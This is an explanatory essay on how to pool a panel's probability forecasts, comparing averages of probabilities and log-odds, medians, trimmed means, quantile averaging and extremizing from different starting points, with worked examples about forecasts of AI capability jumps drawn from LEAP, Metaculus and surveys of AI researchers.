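The main technical objection to averaging is a result in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010), where Ranjan and Gneiting showed that if two or more different forecasts are each calibrated, any weighted average that uses more than one of them is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too close to the overall rate at which the events happen. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera with a related proof in 1995.

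Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters answer 100 questions about possible AI advances, and five of the advances happen. One is an outsider who knows only this overall rate and gives every advance a 5% chance. The other is an insider who can rule out 90 of the advances and gives each of the other ten a 50% chance.

| Questions | Insider | Outsider | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Share that happen |
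|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 18.7% | 50% |
| 90 | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The average of probabilities is too low on the ten live questions and too high on the other ninety, because it gives half the weight to the outsider's forecast, which contains no information that the insider lacks.

The general reason involves variance, which measures how much something moves around its mean. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome (coded as 1 or 0) equals the forecast's own variance, so the pooled forecast's covariance with the outcome is the average of the members' variances. But when the members' forecasts differ, some of their movements cancel out, and the pooled forecast's variance is smaller than that average. As a result, the frequency of events tends to rise by more than one percentage point for each point that the pooled forecast rises. In the example,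 the frequency rises by 50 points when the pooled forecast rises by 25, from 2.5% to 27.5%.

This is a serious objection to treating the average as a final forecast, but it doesn't show that averaging log-odds is better for unlikely events. The "middle" in the example is 5%, not 50%, so a correction should move the 27.5% average towards 50%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 18.7%, which increases the error. Averaging log-odds does better on the ninety questions that the insider has ruled out, but only because a forecast of zero overrides all the others, which would be disastrous if the insider were wrong.

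Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy still averages the probabilities, but then adjusts the average with a flexible curve, based on the beta distribution, which they fit to past outcomes. They illustrated it with rain forecasts from a statistical model and from the US National Weather Service. Rain forecasters get a new outcome every day, but someone forecasting capability jumps has far fewer outcomes to fit a curve to and may have to guess the size of the correction.

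The theorem also assumes that the panel's members are calibrated. *Forecast combinations*, a 2022 review of more than 50 years of research, reports Stephen Hora's finding that averaging can improve calibration when individual forecasters are overconfident. If events to which sceptics give a 1% chance happen 5% of the time, a rule that raises their forecasts helps. Mennen uses the reverse argument to explain why averaging log-odds has done well in large comparisons. Averaging log-odds tends to give more extreme results, and if those panels were underconfident, almost any method that made their forecasts more extreme would have helped. If a panel is too sure that nothing will happen, its forecast needs to be less extreme.

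### One model or many

Sevilla would settle the dispute by using different rules for different kinds of forecaster. He would average the probabilities of people who reason from a single model, and the log-odds of people who weighed competing models and each other's arguments before giving a number. Sevilla calls the first kind hedgehogs and the second foxes, after the saying that a fox knows many things but a hedgehog knows one big thing.

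*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* gives the example of someone who estimates when transformative AI will arrive under two different assumptions. The first is that it will come from methods like today's transformers, the neural networks behind current chatbots, and the second is that it will come from emulated minds. These assumptions exclude each other, so the way to combine the estimates is to average the probabilities, weighted by how likely each assumption is.

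Real forecasters are harder to sort. A reader pointed out to Sevilla that assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and that a person's overall judgement is itself a kind of model. Sevilla suggested in reply that the important thing may be how much people's information differs.

Forecasts of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem seem to come from both hedgehogs and foxes. On the LEAP panel, some people relied on history and others on Google DeepMind's statement, which looks like disagreement between hedgehogs. But Dan Mayland considered the history, the prize rules and the progress of AI together, as a fox would.

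Foxes can also disagree because they give the same models different weights. Suppose everyone accepts that a jump has a 1% chance if past trends continue and a 60% chance if AI begins to speed up its own development. A forecaster who says 2% gives the second model about 2% of the weight, and one who says 30% gives it about half. If they chose those weights after seeing different evidence, that is a reason to pool their forecasts through log-odds. If the weights come from basic assumptions about how technology develops, and more discussion wouldn't change them, the forecasters are much more like hedgehogs.

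Nobody on the sample panel gave a probability between 5% and 30%. Random error could produce a gap like that on a panel of ten, but it's what you would expect if the panel had two camps with different models. An organiser who reads the members' reasons and concludes that there are two camps can use both rules. Averaging log-odds within each camp gives 1.5% for the eight low forecasters and 44.5% for the two high ones. Averaging those two probabilities, weighted by camp size, gives 10.1%. This is almost the same as the 10.6% from averaging all ten probabilities, and about three times the 3.3% from averaging all ten log-odds, so nearly all of the difference between the rules comes from how they combine the two camps.

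## The case for the median

An organiser who reports the median can mostly avoid choosing between probabilities and log-odds. Converting forecasts from one scale to the other doesn't change their order, so the middle forecast stays the same. The sample panel's median is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the 60% forecaster said 99%. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, use the median as their standard way of pooling probabilities.

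The choice between probabilities and log-odds affects the median only when a panel has an even number of forecasts and the middle two differ, because the median is then halfway between them. The difference is usually trivial. For example, the midpoint between 2% and 3% is 2.5% in probabilities and 2.45% in log-odds.

### How Metaculus and LEAP calculate it

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, gives newer forecasts more weight, and takes the weighted median, which has half of the total weight on either side. It aims for a figure that responds to big changes of opinion but is fairly insensitive to outliers. By default, it withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, or two years for a question open for twenty, unless the forecaster renews it. It also leaves out forecasts by bots unless a user chooses to include them.

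Withdrawals can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. In an example on Metaculus's help page, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person who forecast 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

In a weighted median, a group needs half the weight, rather than half the people, to control the result. Suppose the sample panel's forecasts had weights from 1 for the oldest to 10 for the newest. Even if the two tail views were the newest, they would have only 19 of the 55 points, and the weighted median couldn't rise above 3%. But the four newest forecasts would have 34 points, so four people who arrived together with a new opinion could outvote the other six.

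LEAP collects its forecasts in separate surveys. Murphy and colleagues weight the experts by background so that the sample resembles the pool they first invited. Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources towards improving the world, made up 28% of respondents to the first survey but only 14% of that pool. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the pool. Weighting changed the two groups' shares to 12% and 16%, but didn't substantially change any of the results.

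LEAP still averages forecasts that have to add up to 100%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but averages for how large AI's impact on society will be on a ten-level scale. Medians can be badly wrong when forecasts have to add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters are sure that one of three laboratories will produce the next capability jump, and each gives a different laboratory 90% and the other two 5% each. The median for every laboratory is 5%, so the medians add up to 15% instead of 100%.

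### How many people it takes to move the median

Suppose several of the highest forecasts on the sample panel all rise to 99%:

| Forecasts that become 99% | Median | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Top four | 2% | 30% | 40% |
| Top five | 50.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Top six | 99% | 70% | 60% |

Four people out of ten can become almost certain that a jump is coming without changing the median. In general, if fewer than half of a panel hold some view, the median stays within the range of everyone else's forecasts, however extreme that view is. The two tail forecasts still count as two people on the high side, and without them the median would be 1.5%. But the median is the same whether those two people say 30% and 60% or both say 3%.

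The median is hard to manipulate. If an organiser averages probabilities, the forecaster who said 60% can raise the result from 10.6% to 14.6% by claiming to be certain. The same exaggeration would not change the median, because that forecaster is already above it.

The same property frustrates people who know more than the other forecasters. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* was confident that forecasters were overstating the chance that Tether, a digital currency, would collapse in 2021. In a market, the critic could have bet heavily against a collapse, but on Metaculus a bluffer's forecast counts as much as an expert's.

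The table also shows how abruptly the median moves once a minority becomes a majority. Two people change their minds between the second row and the last, and the median goes from 2% to 99%. Some real panels are split almost this sharply. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers. One question was when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

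The survey looks more like the sample panel for earlier dates. The researchers' median probability of this full automation within ten years was 0%, and their mean was 6%. For twenty years, the median was 2% and the mean was 12%. A pooled forecast of 0% would get an infinite log score if the event happened, even though at least 15% of those researchers gave it a chance of 10% or more.

### Trimming the panel

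A trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and the average of probabilities. The organiser drops the same number of forecasts from the top and the bottom, then averages the rest.

| Dropped from each end | Sample panel's result |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6% |
| One | 5.6% |
| Two | 2.3% |
| Three | 2% |
| Four | 2% |

Dropping only the 0.5% and 60% forecasts leaves the 30% forecast in the pool, where it accounts for two-thirds of the 5.6% trimmed mean. Trimming this way protects against one absurd answer but not two. If the 30% and 60% forecasts both became 99%, the trimmed mean would rise to about 14%.

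Trimming removes the same number of forecasts from each end, but in a skewed panel the two ends affect the average by different amounts. Removing only the lowest forecast would raise the average from 10.6% to 11.7%, while removing only the highest would lower it to 5.1%. Trimming forecasts of unlikely events therefore usually moves the result towards the sceptics, and the number of forecasts dropped can matter as much as the choice between averaging probabilities and log-odds.

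### Forecasts of a date

Forecasts of when something will happen are harder to pool. In the survey that Adamczewski analysed, half of the researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, while the other half gave the number of years until an event reached a fixed probability. For a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. A number of years has no upper limit, so a few enormous answers can make the mean useless. In a group of a hundred people, for example, one answer of a million years adds 10,000 years to the mean.

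Organisers can avoid this by pooling whole probability distributions, in one of two ways. Suppose forecaster A spreads belief evenly over 2026–2030 and forecaster B spreads it evenly over 2040–2060. One method is to average their quantiles, the dates by which they reach a given probability. A reaches 50% in 2028 and B in 2050, so the pool reaches 50% in 2039. Averaging the dates for every other probability gives an even spread from 2033 to 2045. The other method is to average their probabilities for each date. A gives a 100% chance by 2030 and B gives 0%, so the pooled chance is 50%.

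| | Averaging quantiles | Averaging distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date | 2039 | 2039 |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | 3.5 years | 11.8 years |
| Chance by 2030 | 0% | 50% |
| Chance between 2030 and 2040 | 58% | 0% |
| Chance by 2045 | 100% | 62.5% |

Averaging quantiles gives no chance to the years that A considers certain and a 58% chance to a decade that both forecasters rule out. The pooling rules differ much more here than they do for the sample panel.

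Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives a narrower spread. They found that averaging quantiles did better on economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whether the averaged distributions were overconfident or underconfident. This fits Ranjan and Gneiting's finding that averaging calibrated probabilities gives a forecast that isn't sharp enough.

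Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, objects that the spread of averaged quantiles doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If B's range moved a century later, to 2140–2160, averaging quantiles would give 2083–2095, still only twelve years wide, although the forecasters would disagree by more than a century. When an organiser averages distributions instead, the pooled variance is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their mean dates, so more disagreement means more uncertainty.

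Cooke tested both methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the averaged quantiles as inaccurate statements of uncertainty in 28 of the studies, and the averaged distributions in only two. Averaging quantiles gave much more precise forecasts, but they were wrong too often.

Both results can be right. Economists forecasting next year's inflation see much the same data, so their ranges probably overlap a great deal. Cooke's formulas show that averaging quantiles removes the most uncertainty when the experts' ranges barely overlap, as is likely when they disagree about whether a capability jump is close.

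Even an organiser who wants only one best guess may do better to average the experts' distributions first and then take the median. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found that this gave a 46% improvement over combining the experts' median answers.

Using the median throughout avoids having two methods, as long as there is a clear middle forecaster. Adamczewski chose it because taking the median of the years gives the same result as taking the median of the probabilities. This isn't true for A and B alone, since averaging their dates gives a very different forecast from averaging their probabilities. If a third forecaster agrees with B, both medians give 2040–2060. But the chance by 2030 is then zero, compared with 33% if the organiser averages the three distributions.

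Adamczewski found a similar pattern for every milestone examined. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so it assigns less probability to very early and very late dates. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and thought averaging the probabilities was a reasonable alternative. Averaging log-odds wasn't possible, because in nearly every year many of the researchers' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

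LEAP usually takes the median of each quantile separately, which also understates the total uncertainty. When experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, their median lower quartile was 9% and their median upper quartile was 28%. When Murphy and colleagues averaged the experts' full distributions instead, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. They publish both ranges and warn that the 9% to 28% range isn't a normal confidence interval.

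A median date alone can also hide a large chance of an early arrival. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about an AI system settling a Millennium Prize Problem and having its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. When 17 people had answered, the median date was December 2035, but the pooled forecast gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. Adamczewski recommends always reporting at least two points on the probability curve, such as the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%.

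### Are the minority's answers just noise?

The best reason to ignore a 60% forecast is that it might be a mistake. Random errors in low forecasts raise the average, because someone who believes 1% can err by at most one point downwards but by up to 99 points upwards. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) points out that the median doesn't have this problem. If ten people all believe 1% and one of them enters 50% by accident, the average is 5.9% and the median is still 1%.

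Careless and joking answers are common enough in ordinary surveys to affect estimates of rare events. Scott Alexander's 2013 essay *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%* is about such answers. If 4% of a large panel answered at random, averaging 50%, and everyone else said 1%, the overall average would be about 3%. Random answers could therefore triple the apparent risk of a capability jump even if no respondent sincerely expected one.

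It is less plausible that 4% of LEAP's experts answer at random. Murphy and colleagues pay them $2,000 for a full year of surveys, offer prizes for accuracy, and show them background data with each question. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the written explanations averaged 92 words. The researchers also checked whether careless answers could explain why the public expects slower progress than the experts do. They split the public by accuracy in other studies, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

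An organiser can estimate how noisy the forecasts would have to be to justify using the median. Suppose each tail view on the sample panel has some chance of being a slip, and the organiser would replace a slip with 1.9%, the average of the other eight forecasts.

| Chance that each tail view is a slip | Expected average of probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 2.8% |
| 99.3% | 2% |

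So an organiser who would otherwise average probabilities needs to be almost certain that both high forecasts are slips before noise alone justifies reporting 2%. That certainty might be reasonable for anonymous answers on a website, but it's hard to defend when both forecasters have explained their reasoning.

The median also can't correct an error that most forecasters share. In the AI researchers' survey, the wording of the question shifted answers widely. Researchers who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave a median probability of 50% that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Comerford found that asking the public for probabilities of different inflation rates systematically misrepresents people's beliefs, especially those of people less comfortable with numbers.

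One of LEAP's questions confused even its organisers. They asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the first report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The institute corrected the wording. If panellists had misunderstood the question too, the median would have reflected whichever interpretation was more common.

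A careful reader can look like an outlier. On LEAP's Millennium Prize question, anyone who knew about the two-year wait in the Clay rules had good reason to give a very low forecast for 2027. If most of the panel had missed that rule, taking the median would have removed the effect of the few who had read it.

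## The case for extremizing, and from what starting point

An average or median can't fall outside the range of a panel's forecasts, so it is too moderate when forecasters have different evidence that points the same way. If ten people start at 50% and each moves to 60% because of a separate piece of evidence, every average and the median will also be 60%, but someone who had all ten pieces would reach 98%.

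Extremizing is meant to recover some of that lost confidence. From the usual starting point of 50%, it lowers forecasts for unlikely events, as when it moved the sample panel from 3.3% to 0.6%. But few people would start at 50% for a capability jump, and with a different starting point, extremizing can raise the forecast instead.

### Noise and partial information

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Jonathan Baron and colleagues argue that noise and partial information pull pooled forecasts too close to 50%. Noise has this effect on an average of probabilities but not on the median and, arguably, not on an average of log-odds.

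Partial information affects all three rules. Forecasters who know they have seen only some of the evidence sensibly stay closer to the forecast they would have made with none. But the panel as a whole has seen more of the evidence than any one member, so it has grounds for more confidence than its members express.

Baron and colleagues show that multiplying the log-odds of the pooled forecast by a constant can roughly correct both problems, though the average and the median need different constants. With a constant of 1.5, the sample panel's average probability falls from 10.6% to 3.9% and its median from 2% to 0.3%. In principle, comparing the corrections for the average and the median can also separate the causes. If the average needs a much larger correction than the median over many resolved questions, noise probably explains the difference.

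For unlikely events, noise and partial information can call for opposite corrections. Noise makes an average of small probabilities too high, so the organiser should lower it. Forecasters who each have only part of the evidence stay too close to their starting probability, which for a capability jump might be 1%. If their evidence suggests a jump is coming, the organiser should raise the pooled forecast. Extremizing from 50% moves a forecast further from 50%, so it lowers a small probability in both cases.

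### How much the evidence overlaps

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, think that forecasters disagree mainly because they use different information. Even two people who follow the same campaign speech may use different information, if one concentrates on the content and the other on the audience. Satopää and colleagues find the traditional explanation, measurement error, implausible. In that explanation, everyone tries to work out the same true probability and makes small random mistakes, which averaging cancels.

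On this view, the ideal pooled forecast is the one someone would make with all the forecasters' information. But an organiser who sees only the probabilities can't tell how much of that information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. The chance that the coin is two-headed is now 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin, it should be 4/5.

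Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads at 2/3. If two forecasters each see a different flip land heads, both will say 2/3, but together they have seen two heads, which justifies 3/4.

| What two forecasters saw | Each forecast | Correct pooled forecast |
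|---|---|---|
| The same flip of either coin | 67% | 67% |
| Separate flips of a coin with an unknown bias | 67% | 75% |
| Separate flips of a coin that is fair or two-headed | 67% | 80% |

In the basket example, each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, so two heads raise them from 1:1 to 4:1. With an unknown bias, the forecasters learn less from the second head than from the first, because they already suspect that the coin favours heads. The odds rise only to 3:1.

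The information-diversity model of Satopää and colleagues allows for any amount of overlap between forecasters' information. It treats information as a pool of tiny pieces, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if the pieces in favour outweigh the rest. Each forecaster sees the total of some of the pieces. If two forecasters each see 30% of the pool and both say 70%, the best pooled forecast depends on how many pieces they both see.

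| Share of each forecaster's information that the other also has | Best pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| All | 70% |
| Half | 77% |
| None | 92% |

Even moderate overlap in forecasters' information removes most of the case for extremizing. When half of each forecaster's information is shared, the correction is only 7 points, compared with 22 when none is shared.

Toby Ord gives an example in which no ordinary correction works. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and gives one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards and privately estimate the chance that C will win. A says 50%, so A can't have the king, because anyone holding it would say 0%. B also says 50%, so B doesn't have it either, which means C has the king and is certain to win.

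Extremizing from 50% would leave the forecast at 50%, however large the factor. Starting from one in three, C's chance before anyone looked at a card, moves the forecast in the right direction. A factor of 1.5 gives 59%, but no finite factor gives 100%. Ord concludes that a list of probabilities isn't enough to determine the right answer, and that any pooling rule needs assumptions about how the forecasters' information fits together.

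Neyman and Roughgarden describe an even clearer case, in which two experts each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and must say whether the bits differ. Both always say 50%, although the two bits together settle the question. Evidence about a capability jump could also be more informative in combination. One forecaster might know that a company has found a better training method, and another might know that the company has enough computing power to use it. If the jump requires both, each forecaster might raise their estimate only slightly, while someone who knew both facts would expect the jump.

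### Measuring from a starting point

To extremize from a starting point other than 50%, the organiser uses this formula:

extremized log-odds = b + d(L − b)

L is the pooled log-odds, b is the log-odds of the starting point, and d is the extremizing factor. A factor of 1 leaves the pooled forecast unchanged, a larger factor moves it away from the starting point, and a factor between 0 and 1 moves it toward the starting point. If the starting point is 50%, b is zero.

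A medical example shows what can go wrong with a 50% start. Neyman describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive for someone who has it than for someone who doesn't. After one positive test, the chance of having the disease is about 1%. Suppose two doctors each test the same patient, get a positive result, and say 1%. If the tests are independent, the correct forecast is about 9%.

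| Starting point | Factor | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 9% |

Extremizing from 50% lowers the patient's chance of having the disease back to 0.1%, where it was before the two positive tests. Both doctors have evidence for the disease, but the formula treats 1% as evidence against it because 1% is below 50%.

The same thing can happen on the sample panel, whose pooled log-odds are −3.37:

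| Starting point | L − b | Result with a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.37 | 0.6% |
| 10% | −1.18 | 1.9% |
| 5% | −0.43 | 2.7% |
| 2% | +0.52 | 4.3% |
| 1% | +1.22 | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | +3.53 | 16.7% |

Extremizing moves a forecast away from its starting point, so it lowers 3.3% if the starting point is 50% and raises it if the starting point is 2%. If the two panel members who say 2% started at 50%, they must have found evidence that cut the odds of a jump by a factor of 49. If they started at 2%, they have found nothing that changed their minds. The members who say 1% have cut the odds by a factor of 99 if they started at 50%, and roughly halved them if they started at 2%.

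A forecaster who starts with a low base rate and has no other evidence will give a low forecast. Extremizing from 50% treats that forecast as evidence against the event, and counts the same base rate again for every forecaster who used it. The error grows with the extremizing factor. If the panel's ten members had completely independent evidence, the correct factor would be ten, and the panel's forecast would be 79% when extremized from 2% but about two in a quadrillion when extremized from 50%.

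A lower starting point gives a higher result because the formula holds the forecasts fixed, so a lower start means that the forecasters' evidence must have moved them further up. The organiser therefore needs the starting point that the forecasters used. If historians discovered that jumps were rarer than previously thought, the organiser shouldn't just lower b, which would raise the pooled forecast. The panel members would have to revise their own forecasts first, and most would presumably lower them.

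### Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee

Neyman and Roughgarden wanted a factor that an organiser could use without knowing how the experts' evidence overlaps. In their model, the organiser chooses a pooling rule, and an adversary then chooses the pattern of overlap that makes the rule perform worst. They score the rule by how much it reduces expected squared error compared with reporting the prior, the estimate everyone would give before seeing any evidence. They then compare this reduction with the one that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve.

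| Number of experts | Copy a random expert | Average the estimates | Average, then extremize from the prior | Factor used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 23% | 1.62 |

Each percentage is the share of the benchmark's reduction that a method guarantees. For ten experts, extremizing guarantees 23%. Neyman and Roughgarden also proved that no rule ignoring the prior can guarantee more than 19%, so the higher guarantee depends on knowing the experts' prior.

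As the number of experts grows, the recommended factor approaches the square root of 3, or about 1.73. In one example, the best factor for ten experts is ten if their evidence is independent and one if they all have the same evidence. The recommended factor is a compromise, because a factor near either extreme would do badly if the adversary chose the opposite case.

The guarantee requires the experts' evidence to have diminishing returns, in a sense that Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. If any two groups of experts both learn what one more expert knows, the first group must be able to predict the second group's estimate at least as well as before. Ord's cards and the two random bits violate this condition, because learning one card or bit makes the other more valuable. The experts must also share a prior and draw the correct conclusions from their own evidence.

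The theorem is about averages of numerical estimates, such as forecasts of economic growth. Suppose growth has averaged 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The predictions average 1.3%, and extremizing that average away from 3% by the factor recommended for three experts gives 0.6%.

Jaime Sevilla applied the same factor to the average of log-odds. For the ten members of the sample panel, this gives 0.4% when starting from 50% and 4.5% when starting from 2%. But the theorem applies to the average of probabilities, if the organiser counts an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, and not to the average of log-odds. Extremizing the panel's average probability of 10.6% gives 15.9% when starting from 2%, more than three times the 4.5% from Sevilla's method. Starting from 50% gives −14%, which is not a valid probability.

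Sevilla had been wary of extremizing because researchers could choose the factor after seeing the outcomes, and one study of geopolitical questions put the best factor anywhere between 1.16 and 3.92. Deriving the factor from theory prevents this. After the method also did well on Metaculus questions, Sevilla tentatively recommended it as a default, starting from 50%. He was more hesitant about starting from a historical rate, mainly because he knew of little academic precedent, and suggested it only where that rate was reasonably constant. He agreed with a commenter who replied that, although a historical rate might be arbitrary, 50% is too, and the historical rate is probably closer to where the forecasters started.

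Neyman had reservations about this use of the theorem. He was unsure what a prior means when people pool log-odds, and he thought the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data. He also suggested that a measure related to the log score would suit the problem better than squared error. Squared error barely separates forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, so a guarantee about it is little help in choosing between them.

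Neyman also suspects that a fixed factor isn't ideal, and that organisers should extremize less when forecasts are close together, because the forecasters probably have more information in common. By that reasoning, the sample panel's wide spread would justify a larger factor, but only if its members disagree because they have seen different evidence. If they instead hold rival models, only one of which can be right, the mixture argument for averaging probabilities applies, and there is no unshared evidence for extremizing to recover.

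### When to pull the forecast back

In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2019), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues define extremizing as moving the average of probabilities further from the base rate. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%. Anti-extremizing moves the average towards the base rate or even past it.

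Anti-extremizing can be right when experts share evidence that the organiser hasn't seen. In a model that Lichtendahl and colleagues use, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default. They initially consider every default rate equally likely, so their first forecast is 50%. Each then sees the outcomes of two earlier loans. An expert who sees two defaults forecasts 75%, and one who sees a single default forecasts 50%.

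| The experts' forecasts | Average | Correct if they saw four different loans | Correct if they had one loan in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

If the experts who say 75% and 50% saw four different loans, three of the four ended in default, and the organiser should extremize the average to 67%. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, because the expert at 75% saw only defaults. Together they saw two defaults among three loans, so the correct forecast is 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

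Pulling the average back can be right even when the experts share no evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues also model whether a new product will make a profit in its first year. With their settings, every expert starts at 19%. If one expert then says 36% and another says 5%, the average is 20%, but the correct forecast is 15%. The experts' evidence nearly cancels out, but having more evidence makes it clearer that products of this kind usually lose money.

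In this example, one forecast is above the base rate and the other is below it, which forecasting researchers call bracketing. The later published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, describes bracketing as a promising sign that the organiser should consider anti-extremizing. On several public data sets, its method anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases, and did so much more often when there was bracketing.

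Those results may not carry over to panels of people. In the 2019 version, the forecasts came from three machine-learning models trained on the same records of about a million mortgages or 73,000 used cars. The researchers could directly calculate the base rates, which were 8.5% for mortgage defaults and 12.3% for defective cars.

The sample panel brackets a base rate of 2%, with four forecasts below it and four above. An organiser who starts from that rate should therefore be cautious about raising the pooled forecast from 3.3% to 4.3%. The panel would not bracket a base rate of 0.1%, because every forecast is above it.

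### Where a base rate could come from

The historical record of technology doesn't give a clear starting point for extremizing. AI Impacts' figures imply a chance of about 1% per decade if one counts large, robust discontinuities by year, but about 13% if one counts them by data point. With an extremizing factor of 1.5, starting from 1% raises the sample panel's forecast to 5.9%, while starting from 13% lowers it to 1.6%.

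Forecasting sites offer another possible base rate, the share of past questions that resolved "yes". That share was about 36% on Metaculus when Sevilla tested the idea. Starting from 36% would lower the sample panel's forecast to 0.8%. A site-wide rate makes some sense for correcting thousands of assorted questions at once, but it provides very little evidence of how likely capability jumps are. It also depends on which questions people choose to ask.

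The commenter who defended historical rates suggested two alternatives. In one, an organiser who asks the same question every year could use last year's pooled forecast as the starting point. If the sample panel had pooled to 2% last year and 3.3% this year, the organiser would treat the increase as the effect of new evidence and extremize the forecast to 4.3%. This method would suit a panel like LEAP, which surveys its members repeatedly, but it can't correct the first forecast. It also assumes that the members are reacting to news rather than thinking harder about what they already knew.

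The other suggestion is to recruit both experts and people with calibration training but little knowledge of AI. The second group would answer without doing much research, and their pooled forecast would be the starting point for the experts. This might work for familiar kinds of event, but people who know little about AI may have no sensible starting point for a jump in some specialised ability.

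An organiser could also ask the panel members what probability they would have given before looking at the evidence, and their answers might differ a lot. The forecaster at 60% might have started at 1% and found strong evidence, or might have started at 40% because they expect AI to speed up its own development. In the second case, their evidence is much weaker than a shared 2% base rate would imply, and extremizing from 2% would exaggerate it.

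### When forecasters read the same papers

Lichtendahl and colleagues also worked out how to weight n equally well-informed experts when the correlation between any two experts' evidence is ρ. If each expert's evidence is fairly weak, their result is close to the starting-point formula with this factor:

d = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a large panel, this is approximately 1/ρ, so a factor of 1.73 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. The sample panel's results show how quickly the case for extremizing weakens as the correlation rises:

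| Correlation between experts' evidence | Factor for ten experts | Result from a 2% start | Result from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 79% | Almost 0% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 9.2% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the starting point matters much less. An organiser who thinks the panel has read mostly the same papers and news can leave the pooled forecast as it is without choosing a base rate.

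AI forecasters probably share much of their evidence. Published benchmark results and company announcements are available to everyone, and LEAP shows its panel background data with each question. Many of the LEAP forecasters who gave high probabilities on the Millennium Prize question cited the same statement by the head of Google DeepMind. If twenty people raise their forecasts because of one statement, the panel still has only one piece of evidence for the increase. Neyman similarly warns that a patient who treats two medical tests as independent will become too confident if one is more likely to give a false positive when the other does.

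Sceptics can also rely on the same evidence. If most of a panel takes a 1% estimate from the same paper, extremizing from 50% with a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 0.1%, although nobody has found any further reason for doubt. Discussion within a panel also reduces the need to extremize, because members learn what the others know before they answer. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that extremizing did little for teams of superforecasters, who were already good at sharing information.

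But a high correlation is hard to reconcile with forecasts that range from 0.5% to 60%. People who have read the same papers and still disagree that much must be interpreting them differently. The models behind extremizing don't allow for this kind of disagreement, because they assume that everyone starts from the same prior and draws the correct conclusion from their own evidence.

These models also assume that each forecaster is calibrated. Lichtendahl and colleagues say that an organiser can correct miscalibrated forecasts before pooling them, but to do this the organiser must know how often events that forecasters call unlikely happen. If a panel's 1% forecasts are five times too low, extremizing them away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 makes them about fifty times too low.

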